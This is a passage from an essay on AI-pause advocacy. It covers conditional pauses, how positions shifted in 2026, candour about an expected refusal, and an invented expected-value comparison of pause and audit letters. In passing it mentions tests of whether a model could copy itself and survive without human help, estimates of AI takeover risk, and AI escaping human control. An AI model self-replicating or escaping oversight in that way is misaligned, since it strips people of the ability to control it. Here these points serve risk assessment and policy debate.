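A *conditional pause* is a compromise on timing in which developers agree now to stop when tests show that a model has become dangerous, and to resume only with good evidence that the danger has gone. In a 2023 debate about pausing AI, one contributor suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and survive without human help. The developer would stop once the model could do, say, 80 per cent of the necessary subtasks with 80 per cent reliability.

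A conditional pause is easier to grant than an immediate halt, because nobody has to give up anything they already do, and few people will openly defend building a system that tests have shown to be very dangerous. Researchers would also get to study stronger models before the pause began. But a condition is harder to explain briefly and easier to game, and it might trigger the pause too late. The same contributor opposed a public campaign for any pause, arguing that companies under public pressure would do safety work that looks good, while the most useful work is technical and hard to explain.

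By late 2026, the dispute over conditions had extended to proposed laws. Amodei wants governments to be able to block models that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, agrees, but he thinks the science of assessing risk is too weak to avoid contested judgement calls. He would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Such a limit doesn't require anyone to decide whether a particular model is dangerous. If he is right about the science, a conditional pause may win agreement easily because people can argue later about whether the condition has been met.

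The choice between slowing and stopping raises a similar problem. A reply to *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, another LessWrong post, argues that the usual reasons for preferring a slowdown apply equally to a pause. If researchers turn out to need stronger models to make progress, they can end the pause and proceed slowly. The reply also argues that people who ask how anyone would know when to end a pause should explain how they would know it was safe to continue.

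### Who changed position in 2026

MIRI's *Summary* (April 2026) compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. It finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all but one, where governments build the means to stop AI development and then probably use them for a long halt. The institute admits that its efforts, including decades of research, failed to prevent what it calls the current emergency. By the autumn, MIRI was writing that the global conversation on AI had begun.

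The people asking for less have moved further. Amodei has come to support slowing down, though he still rejects a pause. The number of AI company employees supporting *Pacing the Frontier* has risen to 1,386. Not all of them want much restraint. A comment thezvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes many supporters as wanting radical change to arrive only slightly later, once people can control the systems better.

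The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group to which Lifland belongs, also made a large request. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group wanted the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown", which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year. On 1 December Lifland wrote that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate the slowdown. His first step is more drastic than the one Axios described, but the goal is much the same.

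A request that sounded radical in 2023 can be the moderate option now. Amodei's November essay proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lifland welcomes the proposal but calculates, on fairly generous assumptions, that it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years.

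The two sides may disagree mainly about how much those two months are worth. If each month of delay lets researchers remove a little more of the risk, campaigners should take the months they can get. If only a delay of many years would make much difference, winning the waiting period gives campaigners almost nothing except practice. People who disagree about this will disagree about tactics even if they fear AI equally.

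### Can authors admit that they expect a refusal?

When Szilard asked colleagues to sign his petition, he told them that the chance of influencing events might be small. Whether such an admission weakens a warning depends on the effect its authors want. If they hope to make private worry common knowledge, the admission should do little harm, because readers still learn that respected scientists are worried. It also gives a student looking for a research problem no reason to dismiss the warning.

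Admitting that failure is expected does more damage to the request itself. A laboratory that reads a prediction of its own refusal learns that refusing will surprise nobody, and a possible signatory may decide that signing is pointless. The admission also reveals any attempt at the door-in-the-face technique. There seems to be no experiment comparing the same appeal with and without a forecast of failure, so the size of these effects is unknown.

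Keeping the forecast private is not in itself deceptive. People apply for jobs they don't expect to get, and we don't consider that dishonest. A request implies that the person wants the thing, and perhaps that there is some point in asking, but not that they expect to get it. Authors do deceive people if they call a pause likely when they believe it is unlikely, or demand a halt they don't want.

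Signatories and donors have a stronger claim than newspaper readers to know how likely a warning is to fail. Signatories lend it their reputations and donors give it money, and some might refuse if they knew the odds. Informing them privately, as Szilard did, satisfies that claim without telling the public that the warning is expected to fail.

Moderates also have a problem with candour. *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* argues that it is dishonest for anyone who believes in extinction risk to work on AI policy without making that belief abundantly clear. Shlegeris says he can express his harsher views privately to the people who need to hear them, but this excludes voters. A reasonable rule allows silence but not falsehood, so a lobbyist for audits may keep quiet about wanting a halt but shouldn't deny it if asked. ControlAI has faced a similar complaint. One critic suspected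 that its earlier campaign against deepfakes exaggerated their danger to slow AI down, and the post's author denied that the campaign was misleading.

### A worked estimate

Suppose some scientists are choosing between a letter that demands a pause and one that asks for outside audits. They score each possible benefit and harm in units, with 100 units for a pause that happens, and multiply each score by its probability. All the numbers in this example are invented.

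| Possible result of demanding a pause | Chance | Value | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pause happens | 1% | 100 | 1.0 |
| Regulation comes earlier | 10% | 8 | 0.8 |
| Useful research begins | 20% | 3 | 0.6 |
| A backlash | 10% | −10 | −1.0 |
| The authors lose credibility | 30% | −2 | −0.6 |
| **Total** | | | **0.8** |

The benefits add up to 2.4 and the costs to 1.6, so making the demand is better than staying silent. But this result depends on the 1 per cent chance of a pause. Without that chance, the net total is −0.2, and the letter does slightly more harm than good. These scientists are relying on an unlikely outcome, so if they say they are writing only to start a conversation, they have misunderstood their own reasons.

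The request for audits has a 30 per cent chance of a gain worth 5, and making it subtracts 0.2. Its expected value is therefore 1.3, which is 0.5 higher than that of the demand for a pause. This lead is fragile, because changing any one of the following inputs while holding the others fixed would reverse it.

| Input | Invented figure | The demand for a pause wins if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the pause | 1% | above 1.5% |
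| Value of the pause | 100 | above 150 |
| Chance of earlier regulation | 10% | above about 16% |
| Chance of useful research | 20% | above about 37% |
| Chance of a backlash | 10% | below 5% |
| Chance of lost credibility | 30% | below 5% |
| Chance of winning audits | 30% | below 20% |
| Value of the audits | 5 | below about 3.3 |

The top row is the most troubling, because nobody can tell a 1 per cent chance of a pause from a 1.5 per cent chance. Estimates of a backlash are almost as unreliable, since the evidence on harms is thin. The indirect benefits are less decisive than their defenders suggest, because they total 1.4 and alone would barely exceed the value of the audits, even if the letter caused no harm.

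Someone who thinks a pause would save humanity may value it at 10,000 units rather than 100. The direct route is then worth 100 units, which would far outweigh everything else if the harms stayed the same. But the harms grow too. If the letter makes a later pause one percentage point less likely, for example by turning one political party against the idea, it loses the same 100 units.

A real estimate helps show what these units might mean. *The current bottleneck is political will* reports two tentative estimates by Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, of the risk that AI takes over. He put the risk at 45 per cent in roughly today's world, where about ten people in each company try to put safety measures in place, and at 7 per cent with a strong, enforced international agreement and a slowdown. If that drop of 38 percentage points is worth 100 units, audits worth 5 units would have to cut the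 risk by 1.9 points. Greenblatt has since estimated a smaller reduction, and a six-month pause would achieve far less than his strong agreement. A scientist who doubts that audits could cut the risk by nearly two points should value them at less than 5 units, and below 3.3 units demanding a pause becomes the better choice.

### When to make both requests

If the two letters don't affect each other, sending both is worth 2.1 units, more than sending either alone. In practice they probably will affect each other. Association with the demand for a pause might reduce the chance of winning audits, which is 30 per cent when the audit letter is sent alone. Sending both is still better than asking only for audits as long as that chance stays above 14 per cent.

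The pair may be worth less for two other reasons. The "earlier regulation" in the first table might be the same audits that the second letter asks for, in which case they should be counted only once. Removing those 0.8 units lowers the pair's value to 1.3, no better than asking for audits alone. Officials might also grant the audits and consider the matter closed. If that eliminated the 1 per cent chance of a pause, the pair would be worth 1.1, and the scientists would do better to ask only for audits.

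A demand with no hope of success can also help by making audits easier to win. It loses 0.2 units by itself, but raising the chance of winning audits by four percentage points would make up the loss. Experiments on polite radical demands have neither established nor ruled out such a benefit.

Since 2024, alongside the halt, MIRI has asked governments and laboratories to install an "off-switch". This is the set of legal and technical arrangements that would let them stop dangerous AI development if they ever decided to. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by MIRI's governance team, argues that even people who doubt that AI will escape human control should want an off-switch, because the same monitoring and enforcement would help against terrorism and other national security threats.

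The two requests fit together well because the smaller one is part of the larger. A government that builds the switch has moved closer to a halt, and MIRI doesn't have to pretend that the switch is enough. *Pacing the Frontier*, which came from employees of AI companies, later asked for something similar, tools that would give society "the option to buy time". The employees may have reached the idea on their own. Even so, an idea that suits both them and MIRI has much better prospects than the halt.

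Separate groups can also divide the work, as MIRI's first argument implies. This helps when the requests conflict. Someone who demands a halt while helping a company launch its next model will have trouble explaining which of the two they believe in. If different people do these things, each can be frank. They should still talk beforehand, or they will miss the overlap between their requests.

### What to write down beforehand

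Anyone can call a refused warning a success afterwards, because something will have happened that its authors like. They can prevent this by recording, before publication, how likely they think a refusal is, which indirect effect they want, how they will measure it and when. For a letter demanding a pause, with invented figures again, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
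| Expected answer | A 98% chance that no leading laboratory pauses within six months |
| Effect sought | Legislators propose limits on the computing power used to train AI |
| Measure | The number of bills in Congress that contain such a limit |
| Expected without the letter | One |
| Success | At least four, two of which cite the letter or copy its wording |
| Date of judgement | Two years after publication |

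The line about what would happen without the letter is the hardest to fill in and the most useful, because it keeps the authors from taking credit for bills that would have come anyway. They could also add a harm to watch for, such as losing access to officials who used to meet with them.

Such a record would have shortened the argument over ControlAI's 112 lawmakers. A target set a year earlier would at least have shown whether 35 MPs was more or fewer than the group itself had expected. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, one donor asked for something similar: a list of the institute's outputs and budgets for the past several years, with any later effects. An employee answered that MIRI's work is high-variance, meaning that it may achieve a great deal or nothing. That is a fair description of a long shot, and a single failure would be little evidence of whether the attempt was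 wise. But even a long shot has earlier stages that can be counted, such as lawmakers who ask for a second meeting or governments that request the draft treaty.

Authors who expect refusal may fear that saying so publicly would discourage supporters. They could instead leave a dated, sealed forecast with a journalist or an archive, with instructions to release it on the day the warning's outcome is judged, and show a copy to signatories who ask. If the Future of Life Institute had done this in March 2023, there would be a record of what Tegmark expected.
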